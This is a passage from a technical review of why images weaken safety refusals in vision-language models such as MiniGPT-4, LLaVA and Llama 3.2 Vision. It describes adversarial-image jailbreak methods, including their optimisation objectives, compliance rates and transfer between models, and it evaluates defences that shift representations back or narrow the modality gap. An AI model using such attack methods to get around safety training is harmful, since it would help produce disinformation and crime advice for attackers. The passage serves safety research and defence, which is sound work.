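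A direct test would train two adapters for the same frozen chat model, one on ordinary visual data and one on the same data with refusals of harmful requests mixed in, and compare them on harmful requests paired with irrelevant pictures. If the first adapter had learned to favour compliance, even a blank image should weaken refusals, and the second adapter should largely prevent this. An easier test would add a firm instruction to decline harmful requests to the system prompt. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues argue that behaviours conveyed through an adapter act like instructions in the prompt, so a stronger prompt can override them. They meant this as a warning that safety training in an adapter gives only a weak guarantee, but it also implies that a learned habit of compliance should be weak and that the firm instruction should restore many of the refusals.

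## The view that an image is a way to steer the model

An adapter that learned a habit of answering during training would weaken refusals by accident. Another view of these failures is that an image can steer the model. Whoever chooses the pixels determines the vectors that the frozen language model receives, and so has some control over its behaviour, much as the writer of a prompt does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) gave this view its standard form in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They optimised the pixels of a single image to change the model's behaviour, and this adversarial image made MiniGPT-4 comply with many kinds of harmful request. The attack left every weight unchanged, unlike the fine-tuning experiments on Llama-2-Chat, also led by Xiangyu Qi, which damaged refusals by changing the weights.

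### Prompt tuning by way of pixels

In prompt tuning, only the block of input vectors $s$ changes, while the language model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Given examples $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of the text an engineer wants, the task is to find

$$\min_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid s).$$

An image reaches the same network through the adapter. Write $E_\phi(x)$ for the image tokens that the vision encoder and adapter, with weights $\phi$, make from an image $x$. The objective of Qi and colleagues is then

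$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid E_\phi(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images they allow. The only difference is that the engineer in the first case sets the vectors directly, and the attacker in the second sets them through the picture. Developers who train an adapter minimise the same kind of sum as well, except that they adjust $\phi$ and use harmless captions as the target text.

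For the target text, Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and the human race. None of the sentences answers a request. The researchers expected the model to generalise from them, as language models often do from a few examples in a prompt, and to become more harmful in general.

Optimising an image is easier than optimising text because pixels vary almost continuously. A text search has to try replacing one word with another, but the error signal that trains an adapter can be carried one step further back, to the image, to calculate which slight changes would help for all the pixels at once. Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. In MiniGPT-4, a 224-by-224-pixel picture takes up 32 image tokens and can have about $10^{362{,}507}$ different sets of pixel values, while a text of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{128}$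 versions.

The count overstates the attacker's freedom. A freely chosen block of 32 input vectors for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna would hold 163,840 numbers, but the Q-Former's 32 output vectors hold only 24,576. An adversarial image is therefore a restricted form of prompt tuning, limited to the vectors this encoder and adapter can produce.

Continuous vectors give more control over a language model than words do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they instead adjusted a single input vector freely, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

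### One image against 40 harmful instructions

For their main test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories and gave each one, together with an image, to the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. They sampled ten answers per instruction and judged them all by hand. Some of the adversarial images were altered versions of an ordinary photograph, with a limit on how much any colour value could change on its scale of 0 to 255. Another had no such limit and looked like noise. The table gives the share of answers that complied.

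| Input alongside the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, changes up to 16 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, changes up to 32 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial image, changes up to 64 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
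| Adversarial image, no cap | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text of the same length | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Every adversarial image raised compliance in every category. The images were optimised to make MiniGPT-4 repeat 66 insulting sentences, but they also made it more willing to write disinformation and give advice on crimes. The optimisation therefore found something more general than a way to make the model repeat those sentences.

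The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The percentages are consistent with a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions across the columns. If so, the last column is based on three instructions and 30 answers, which may be why its rates fluctuate as the cap loosens. Assuming this split, compliance across all 40 instructions rose from about 40% with the ordinary image to about 82% with the uncapped one.

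A starting rate of 40% is also high for a model that is supposed to refuse, and Vicuna's weak safety training probably accounts for much of it. Qi and colleagues compared the adversarial images with an ordinary image, so their results measure the effect of the optimisation rather than $\Delta$, the effect of adding an image.

To check the effect on more prompts, the team gave MiniGPT-4 the opening turns of 1,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from a language model. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of the answers with an ordinary image and 24.7% with the most effective adversarial one. A model trained to rate answers gave low marks to 36.3% with the ordinary image and 56.5% with the adversarial one. Both rates rose with the adversarial image, although the second method's rates were much higher for both images.

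A further test measured toxic language by having the models continue 1,225 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, which tend to draw offensive continuations. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the results. The next table shows the share of continuations with at least one of six toxic attributes, using the most effective adversarial image for each model.

| Model | Language model | Ordinary image | Adversarial image |
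|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 34.8% | 67.2% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna 13B | 34.2% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA, modified | Llama-2-Chat 13B | 9.2% | 52.3% |

The LLaVA in the last row has a frozen backbone, like the other two models in the study. LLaVA's backbone is normally trained, but Qi and colleagues kept Llama-2-Chat frozen to preserve its safety training. Llama-2-Chat had been through much more safety training than Vicuna, including several rounds of learning from human ratings, and one image still raised its toxicity more than fivefold. This is good evidence that careful safety training on text doesn't protect a frozen model from an optimised image.

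However, this result is not quite evidence of a jailbreak, because continuing an offensive sentence with toxic text is different from helping with a harmful request. Qi and colleagues ran the hand-judged test of compliance only on MiniGPT-4.

They also tested whether images steer the model more easily than text does. They replaced the image tokens with 32 tokens of ordinary text and optimised these toward the same target sentences, using about 12 times as much computation. The text ended up further from the objective than even the most tightly capped image. It raised toxicity on MiniGPT-4 to 54.8%, compared with 67.2% for the best image. On the 40 instructions, it increased compliance for insults and disinformation but halved it for violence and crime. By the split above, its overall compliance rate was about 46%, barely higher than with an ordinary picture.

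Qi and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees an advantage for images, and that better methods of searching through text could narrow the gap. The comparison shows that one text method did worse than one image method in 2023.

### The same weakness through gated cross-attention

Llama 3.2 Vision takes in images through cross-attention instead of image tokens, and its language model had far more safety training than Vicuna. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter version and three other models in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025).

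They optimised one image per model so that the model would start its answer to any question with a phrase of agreement, a simpler objective than a collection of insults. The phrase was fixed in one version and varied in the other. They then asked each model harmful questions from SafeBench, a benchmark covering 23 kinds of risk. The table shows the share of unsafe answers. The two text columns are attacks without an image. One starts the model's answer with a phrase of agreement, and the other adds a string of text, found by automatic search, to the question.

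| Model | Question alone | Answer started for the model | Added text string | One image, fixed phrase | One image, varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 2.9% | 14.7% | 23.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 18.5% | 45.3% | 33.2% | 43.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 3.4% | 16.0% | 40.1% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 40.1% | 26.6% | 20.5% | 93.4% |

The Llama 3.2 Vision result directly measures $\Delta$ for a frozen backbone. When the question is given alone, it goes through the original language weights, and the model refused or answered safely 97% of the time. Adding one picture raised the unsafe rate by 45 percentage points in the first version and 62 in the second. Because the model's refusals were intact without the image, neither forgetting nor weak initial training can explain this failure.

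On Llama, the image also does more than supply a few agreeable words. When Rahmatullaev and colleagues started Llama's answer with the phrase, 14.7% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 48.3% when they used an image optimised to produce the same phrase. This is probably because the cross-attention layers read the image again for every word the model writes, so it keeps influencing the answer after the opening. But on Phi-3.5-Vision, the image optimised for the fixed phrase led to fewer unsafe answers than starting the answer with it, and on LLaVA to slightly fewer, although the paper describes its images as consistently stronger than the alternatives. The added text string is also a weak comparison if, as its description as "transferable" suggests, nobody had fitted it to these four models.

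The judge, a version of Llama Guard, received each answer without the question. It therefore classified an empty phrase of agreement as safe, which is an improvement on looking for apologies, but it would also classify an alarming answer to a different question as unsafe. The team compared this judge with a more elaborate one, in which several models deliberate, on answers to SafeBench's own pairs of images and text. The two judges gave 20.4% and 23.6% for Llama, which is close enough, but 16.1% and 3.8% for Phi, so the Phi row needs more caution.

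### What an input can and cannot do to fixed weights

If an image works like a tuned prompt, theory about tuned prompts should indicate how far the image can steer a frozen model. Petrov, Torr and Bibi study these trained prefixes, which prefix tuning adds to every layer and prompt tuning adds only to the first.

Take one attention head, and let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$ when there is no prefix. A single prefix vector $s$ dilutes the rest of the input just as an image token does. If it takes a share $\lambda_i$ of the word's attention, then

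$$A'_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad o'_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i\, W_V s.$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's original output for word $i$ and $W_V$ is one of its fixed matrices. Suppose a word divides its attention between three others in the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the prefix takes half, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is still twice the second. The prefix can't change the relative attention the head gives to the words of the request. It can only add something in the direction $W_V s$, and the request affects only how much is added. A prefix of 32 vectors can combine up to 32 such directions. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the attention over the prefix was nearly the same for every input, so what the prefix added was close to constant.

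"When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" reports experiments on small transformers trained on number puzzles. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning only a prefix while the weights stayed frozen scored 0%. Another transformer was trained equally on four tasks, including both kinds of sorting. Without instructions, it did each about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix could make it do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

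A deeper network with a prefix could even combine two tasks it had already learned, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting, which it had never learned. A low-rank change to the weights of a similar network, with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix, reached 92% on that task.

So a prefix can bring out and combine skills that a network already has, but it may be unable to add a new one. This limits the safety risk less than it might seem, because writing a harmful answer is rarely a new skill for a language model trained on a large part of the web, and neither is following instructions. Petrov and colleagues also conclude from the success of adversarial prompts that safety training masks unwanted skills but leaves them in place. A frozen backbone keeps both the skills and the mask. A roughly constant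 push against the mask would also explain why one image affects so many different requests, and why 66 insults were enough to find it.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar limit with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained network as a predictor over many possible tasks, weighted by how often each appeared in training, and a prompt as evidence about which task is the current one. The right prompt can make the network perform a task it learned in training. For some other tasks, no prompt works well enough, and the weights have to be changed.

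Other results seem to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved something comparable for one attention layer with random, untrained weights, for a broad class of smooth functions. The earlier paper by Petrov and colleagues explains how both kinds of result can be true. A network can have weights that let it look up its answers in the prefix, like entries in a table, without having to change how it attends to the request, but networks trained on text don't normally work this way.

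The proofs also allow the prefix to be as long as necessary, and Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the number of prompt vectors, their size and the width of the network. An attacker who uses an image against MiniGPT-4 has only 32 vectors and can't choose them freely. The theorems show that a model with fixed weights can in principle be steered through its input, but not that an image can make Vicuna do whatever an attacker wants.

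A more practical objection comes from *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which accepts the analysis for shallow networks but found that a prefix considerably changes the attention patterns in modern language models. The original theory allows for this, since a shift in one layer's output alters the vectors that the next layer compares. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* argues that prefixes are instead limited by competition for attention. A prefix that is long compared with the user's text draws too much attention away from it, and a short one has little effect. In MiniGPT-4, 32 image tokens would outweigh a one-line request, and a long request should weaken the image's influence.

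How much of this applies to a vision-language model depends on its adapter:

- In MiniGPT-4, and in BLIP-2 with OPT, the image tokens come before the request, and no position can attend to later ones. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that under this rule input vectors act exactly like a prefix supplied to every layer, so the limits on prefixes carry over.
- In BLIP-2 with FlanT5, the image tokens enter an encoder in which every position attends to every other. From the second layer on, the vectors at the image's positions depend on the request, and the same proof fails.
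- In InstructBLIP the image tokens already depend on the request when they reach the language model, so one adversarial image can push differently for different requests.
- In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, cross-attention adds the image's contribution without taking attention away from the other words.

Gated cross-attention, the design in the last item, avoids the competition that Wang and colleagues describe. To fix weak prefixes, they moved the prefix's contribution out of the shared attention and added it separately, which is close to what gated cross-attention does with an image. In their tests on small training sets, this beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that tuning only the input vectors worked much less well than tuning vectors at every layer. This also suggests an advantage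 for cross-attention, which reaches the language model at many depths.

By this reasoning, an image should be able to steer Llama 3.2 Vision at least as well as it steers MiniGPT-4. The 62-point rise on Llama is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the two studies used different requests, objectives and judges.

### Trained backbones, and images that work on several models

Models with trained backbones have this weakness too, so freezing doesn't explain it. In tests by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was updated in training, went from 18.5% unsafe answers to as much as 87.3%. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) provide much broader evidence in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 models, mostly from the Prismatic family, whose two training recipes both update the language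 model. Every model they attacked could be jailbroken with an image optimised against it. The optimisation took about as long whether or not the language model had been through safety training, and jailbreaking eight models with one image took no longer than jailbreaking one.

An attacker can optimise an image as long as gradients can pass from the model's output back to the pixels, which is possible whether the language model is frozen or trained. Nothing in these results suggests that Llama 3.2 Vision would resist such images better if a developer unfroze its language model and trained it further on ordinary captions.

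Researchers disagree about whether an image optimised on one model also works on others. Qi and colleagues found that it often does. Their best image from MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxicity from 34.2% to 57.5%. But they selected the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and several of the others had no effect on the modified LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer except between nearly identical models, and none between two models that differed only in whether the adapter was first trained by itself. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both combine a Q-Former with Vicuna, so they may be similar enough for images to transfer between them. More recently, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that one image raised average compliance to 58% on models it had not been fitted to. With the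 accompanying text alone, average compliance on those models was about a quarter.

### From optimised images to ordinary ones

Most people who attach a picture to a request have not optimised it. The experiments above give little reason to think that the steering view explains failures with ordinary photographs.

A rough calculation shows that an optimised change to an image affects the model far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose that the effects of small pixel changes add up, so that changing pixel value $k$ by $\delta_k$ shifts the model's tendency to refuse by $g_k \delta_k$. Suppose also that all $n$ pixel values are equally influential, with $|g_k| = g$, and that each changes by $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An attacker picks the sign of every change so that each one makes refusal less likely, for a total effect of $n g \varepsilon$. If the signs are random, most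 of the changes cancel and the typical total is $\sqrt{n}\, g \varepsilon$. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, so the optimised change is about 388 times as strong. Real networks are not linear and pixels are not equally influential, but the gap is so large that we can infer almost nothing about the effect of a random picture from a successful attack.

Adversarial images are fragile, which supports this view. In early trials, Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that saving an image to a file, which rounds its pixel values slightly, could disrupt the attack. Qi and colleagues tried a defence that adds noise to the image and has an image generator redraw it. With the uncapped adversarial image, the defence cut the share of toxic continuations from MiniGPT-4 from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary image (34.8%). It worked less well on the image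 with the smallest changes, cutting the rate from 53.6% to 37.5% at best, and Qi and colleagues expect attackers who plan for the defence to do better. The cleaned image still occupied the same 32 positions, so the extra toxicity had come from a particular pattern of pixels, which an ordinary photograph would be very unlikely to contain by chance.

Ordinary photographs are not random noise, however, and their image tokens may share a component. If that component made refusal less likely, its effects would not cancel out across photographs, and every photograph would make the model slightly less likely to refuse. The steering view allows for such a shared effect but gives no reason to expect one, or to expect it to favour compliance over refusal.

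## The view that images fall outside what safety training covered

One proposal is that ordinary photographs could weaken refusals because all images give the language model vectors unlike those in its safety training. A chat model learns to refuse from written requests, so that training shapes how it responds to sequences of word embeddings, whereas an adapter supplies vectors of another kind. On this view, every image is an out-of-distribution input, and refusals may fail on it just as any neural network skill may fail far from its training examples. An image could therefore weaken refusals even if it depicts nothing and nobody has optimised its pixels.

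Safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do, and new kinds of input are one example. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) credits this idea to Wei and colleagues, who call it "mismatched generalization". Adapter training lets a language model answer questions that include pictures, but it usually contains nothing that would extend the model's refusals to them. The idea fits frozen backbones because it doesn't require the language model's weights to change.

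Researchers can also test this view. If it is right, a blank image should weaken refusals about as much as a photograph does, but describing the photograph in words should not weaken them. Moving the model's internal vectors back to where they would be with text alone should restore the refusals.

### How far image vectors lie from text

Two different distances are involved. The modality gap is the distance between the vectors a model uses for images and those it uses for text. The representation shift is the change in the model's internal vectors when a user adds an image to the same text. For a request $t$ and an image $x$, let $h$ be the vector at the last position of the input, where the model is about to begin its answer. The shift there is

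$$s = h(x, t) - h(t).$$

The first word of a refusal depends on this last vector. Image tokens sit at other positions, so a large gap between image and text vectors can do harm only by shifting the last vector. An image token that no later position attended to would cause no shift. In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, the image's vectors never pass through the language model's own layers, so only the shift can be compared across designs.

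Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, provide the best measurements of the gap for frozen backbones. They kept Vicuna 7B fixed and trained only small networks that map images, video or audio into its input. After every layer, they averaged the image tokens and the text tokens separately and compared the two averages by cosine similarity. Tokens of the same type resembled one another, but image and text tokens pointed in clearly different directions throughout the network. Image tokens also started with larger norms than text tokens and changed much less from layer to layer.

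*Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes the same contrast in adapter-based models. This class includes PaliGemma and Qwen's vision models, which have trained backbones. The paper attributes the contrast to the input layer, where one image token already carries far more meaning than one word embedding.

So the premise of the view holds. The language model does receive something unlike text, and no adapter in these experiments translated pictures into the equivalent of words. But Shukor and Cord also asked which weights each kind of input relies on, and here images and text turned out to be similar. They scored every weight by its size and by the activity passing through it, kept the highest-scoring ones for each dataset, and measured how far the selections overlapped. Two sets of questions about photographs overlapped by 0.69, where 1 would mean identical selections. One of those sets overlapped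 with plain written captions by 0.65, which is nearly as much. (Random selections would have scored about 0.54 if the method kept 70% of the weights and 0.33 if it kept half.)

Images pass through largely the same weights that safety training covered, but they enter as unusual inputs. A frozen model can still describe photographs well from these inputs, so the view has to explain why refusing is more fragile than describing. The obvious answer is that the adapter's training made image tokens work for describing but not for refusing.

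### What a blank image does

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the measurement most directly relevant to frozen models in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, a paper mainly about an attack. They first gave several models 750 harmful instructions without an image, with a blank 500-by-500-pixel image, and with a web photograph related to the harmful subject, then used a classifier to judge the answers. The MiniGPT-4 in this study used a frozen Llama-2-Chat 7B, and MiniGPT-v2 used the same language model with low-rank changes.

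| Model | Backbone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Frozen | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Trained (low-rank) | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained (low-rank) | 26.7% | 51.7% | 62.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained (fully) | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Undisclosed | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | Undisclosed | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

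A blank picture tripled the number of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4, from 21 to 66. This is good evidence that an image with no content and no optimised pixels can weaken the refusals of a well-trained frozen language model. However, the overall rate rose by only six percentage points, and the effect varied by topic. The share of harmful answers rose from 2.7% to 13.3% for fraud and theft but fell from 1.3% to zero for self-harm.

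The study's figures are also imprecise. Llama-2-Chat alone gave one harmful answer to the 750 instructions, while MiniGPT-4 without an image gave 21. The weights are the same and the text is supposed to be the same, so the 20 extra answers must come from the setup, perhaps from the prompt template. The blank picture's effect is more than twice as large as this discrepancy, so the finding holds, but the exact figure is unreliable.

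Two patterns in the table don't fit this view well. Both MiniGPT models started from the same text-only safety training, so images were equally outside what it covered, yet the blank picture raised the rate by 25 points in MiniGPT-v2 and by 6 in MiniGPT-4. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning more parameters does more damage, which would mean that the image's effect depends on changes to the language weights. That may be right, but the two models also have different adapters, and MiniGPT-v2 feeds its language model many more image tokens than the 32 used in MiniGPT-4.

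The content of the picture also matters more than the view suggests, at least in MiniGPT-4, whose language model is frozen. In LLaVA, the blank picture accounts for most of the rise, but in MiniGPT-4 the harmful photograph added 20.7 points and the blank picture only 6, so most of the photograph's effect came from something specific to it. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain this difference, because a blank picture is, if anything, less familiar than a photograph to an adapter trained on captioned photographs.

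The evidence that an image's content hardly matters is much stronger for LLaVA. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) used 1,110 malicious questions from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless photograph that isn't needed to answer it. All three of their models have trained backbones built on Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the questions with the photographs, 57.2% with heavy noise added to the photographs, 56.9% with a blank image, and 1.9% with no image.

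When they replaced each photograph with a written caption, the rate was 5.5%. The caption gives the model much of the same information and also adds irrelevant material to the question, so the large increase comes from presenting that material as an image. The effect was similar but much smaller on 330 elaborate jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA's rate rose from 12.7% without an image to 21.5% with a photograph and 23.9% with a blank image.

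### Features with and without an image

Behaviour alone doesn't show what happens inside the model. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared internal features under three conditions: the original language model reading an instruction, and the vision-language model reading the same instruction without and with an image. They used three LLaVA-family models, built on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3, whose language models had been trained further rather than kept frozen. The instructions came from VLGuard, which pairs each of its safe images with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, so the image alone doesn't indicate whether the instruction is harmful.

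Guo and colleagues averaged the last-layer vectors over each input and plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. For the original language models, harmful and harmless instructions formed separate groups. The vision-language models mostly kept this separation when they read text alone, but the groups overlapped when the input included images. Guo and colleagues attribute these models' vulnerability to the inclusion of images, not to forgetting.

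The text-only half of that comparison suggests that multimodal training left the distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely in place, even in models whose weights changed. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because a model can keep the distinction internally and still refuse less often. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that models did refuse text requests less often after LLaVA-style training.

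The other half has a flaw. With text alone, the team averaged over the words, but with an image they averaged over the words and the image tokens together. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens. Suppose an instruction is 24 tokens long, the image comes first, and a harmful and a harmless instruction about the same picture differ by an average of $\delta$ at the text positions. No image token can attend to words that come after it, so the 576 image vectors are identical in both cases, and the averages differ by

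$$\frac{24}{576 + 24}\,\delta = 0.04\,\delta.$$

Averaging shrinks the distinction between the two instructions to a twenty-fifth of its size but leaves the differences between pictures nearly as large as before. The groups would therefore overlap in the plot even if the model separated the instructions perfectly at every word.

Liu, Shang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the vector at the last position. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, inputs with images and those without formed clearly separate clusters. Blank and noisy images clustered with the photographs, and captions clustered with the plain questions. This shows that adding an image shifts the model's representation almost regardless of the image's content, but a cluster plot can't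 show that the shift causes the unsafe answers.

### Moving the vectors back

To test that, Liu, Shang and colleagues removed the shift while the model was running. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation or CMRM, assumes that the vector for an input with an image is a sound one plus an unwanted displacement that any image would cause. They estimate the displacement with a meaningless image $x'$ and subtract it:

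$$h^* = h(x, t) + \alpha\,\big[h(t) - h(x', t)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They apply it to the last position in every layer, either with a difference computed afresh for each request or with one main direction computed from a whole dataset. (One equation later in the paper subtracts the bracket where this one adds it, presumably a slip.)

When the difference was computed separately for each request, LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate on the malicious questions fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to its 1.9% rate without any image. Using the dataset-wide direction lowered it to 5.4%. The larger LLaVA's unsafe rate fell from 31.8% to 0.8%. The smaller model lost about two points on each of two tests of ordinary ability, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the drop in its unsafe rate.

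This is an impressive drop, but part of it follows from the formula. If the user's picture is blank, then $x = x'$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the equation gives $h^* = h(t)$, the vector the model would have had without an image, so the refusals should return. The result for real photographs is more informative because it shows that the displacement caused by a blank image is close enough to the one caused by a photograph to be used in its place.

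Even so, the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliarity is the cause. If an adapter had learned a tendency to comply, that tendency would also appear at the last position as part of the shift common to all images, and subtracting the common part would remove it too. The same is true of anything else that all images share. CMRM locates the failure in the common part of the shift but doesn't explain why that part is harmful.

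*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) takes a similar approach and also relates the size of the shift to safety. When the shift was larger, more attacks succeeded, and harmful inputs were less clearly separated from harmless ones along the direction associated with refusal. Counteracting the shift made attacks less successful and improved the separation.

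### Narrowing the gap in MiniGPT-4

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, trained the adapter itself to produce image tokens that lie closer to text, rather than applying a correction from outside. They call the method ReGap (it is different from the drift correction of the same name in *Safety Geometry Collapse*). They tested it on models including MiniGPT-4, and theirs is the only experiment of this kind on a model that normally has a frozen backbone.

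They measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate, or MIR, which Huang, Dong and colleagues had introduced in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024) as a gauge of how well pre-training had gone. At each layer $k$, collect the image vectors $f_k^v$ and the text vectors $f_k^t$, rescale both by a factor $\alpha_k$ that makes the average text vector one unit long, and drop outliers, an operation written $\omega$. Then

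$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\; \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big).$$

FID, the Fréchet distance, compares two clouds of points by their means $\mu$ and their covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the points spread out:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

It is zero when both match. In one dimension, it equals the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, clouds with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 are $9 + 1 = 10$ apart.

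Across a handful of models, the unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR after pre-training. Yang and colleagues call these correlations strong, but with so few models they are weak evidence. A correlation has to exceed about 0.88 for five models, or about 0.81 for six, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also aren't independent. The two 7-billion-parameter LLaVAs share one pre-trained adapter and therefore have the same pre-training score, as do the two larger LLaVAs.

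A likelier explanation for some of the correlation is that models with a small gap may be better models overall, and so refuse more reliably. Huang and colleagues designed MIR to reveal poor pre-training, and Shukor and Cord found that, in frozen models, image tokens closer to text were associated with better performance on ordinary tasks.

The training experiment is more convincing than the correlations. MIR is too expensive and numerically unstable to minimise directly, so ReGap adds a simpler penalty to the captioning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$, namely the average squared distance between every image token and every word embedding of the caption at the input layer:

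$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert f_a^v - f_b^t \rVert^2.$$

The team sets the factor $\alpha$ during a warm-up period so that the penalty is about as large as the captioning loss. Without that scaling, the penalty would dominate. In LLaVA, image tokens were initially more than 30 times as far from the text embeddings as the text embeddings were from one another.

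Yang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on the 750 instructions from Li, Guo and colleagues, using three kinds of image, and judged the responses with the same classifier.

| Images | MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4 with ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the harmful request | 48.0% | 37.2% |
| Photographs from the web | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial | 59.5% | 14.8% |
| Average | 54.4% | 30.1% |

If the language model stayed frozen, this comparison is close to a causal test of the view. MiniGPT-4's published recipe trains only one linear layer, so the two versions would differ only in that layer, and changing it would have removed nearly half of the unsafe answers. The paper does not state whether MiniGPT-4's language weights stayed fixed. It describes fine-tuning in general as training all parts of a model together, and its appendix gives settings for low-rank changes to a language model, in the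 style of LLaVA. However, the team says it used each model's official code, and MiniGPT-4's official code keeps the language model frozen, so the language model probably stayed frozen here too.

Most of the improvement in the average comes from the adversarial images, where the rate of unsafe answers fell by 44.7 points to 14.8%. On the other two kinds of image, the average rate fell by 14 points, from 51.9% to 37.8%. The 14.8% is lower than the 26.1% for text-only Vicuna 7B on the same instructions, which Yang and colleagues treat as the best a vision-language model could achieve. An adapter that only restored the language model's own refusals shouldn't beat the language model, so something else must have lowered the rate, unless the version of MiniGPT-4 they trained had a safer language model than that Vicuna.

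Lower ability is one possible explanation. Yang and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 without some of its original training data, which was missing from the official release. The resulting model could not follow the instructions in two other safety benchmarks, so they omitted those results. Zhu and colleagues had already found that MiniGPT-4 tends to produce repetitive or irrelevant text when its training is incomplete, and an irrelevant answer counts as safe. Yang and colleagues read all the responses to check that they were reasonable, which guards against gibberish. But they report no ability scores for MiniGPT-4, with or without ReGap. They also report no MIR for it, so there is no direct evidence that its gap narrowed.

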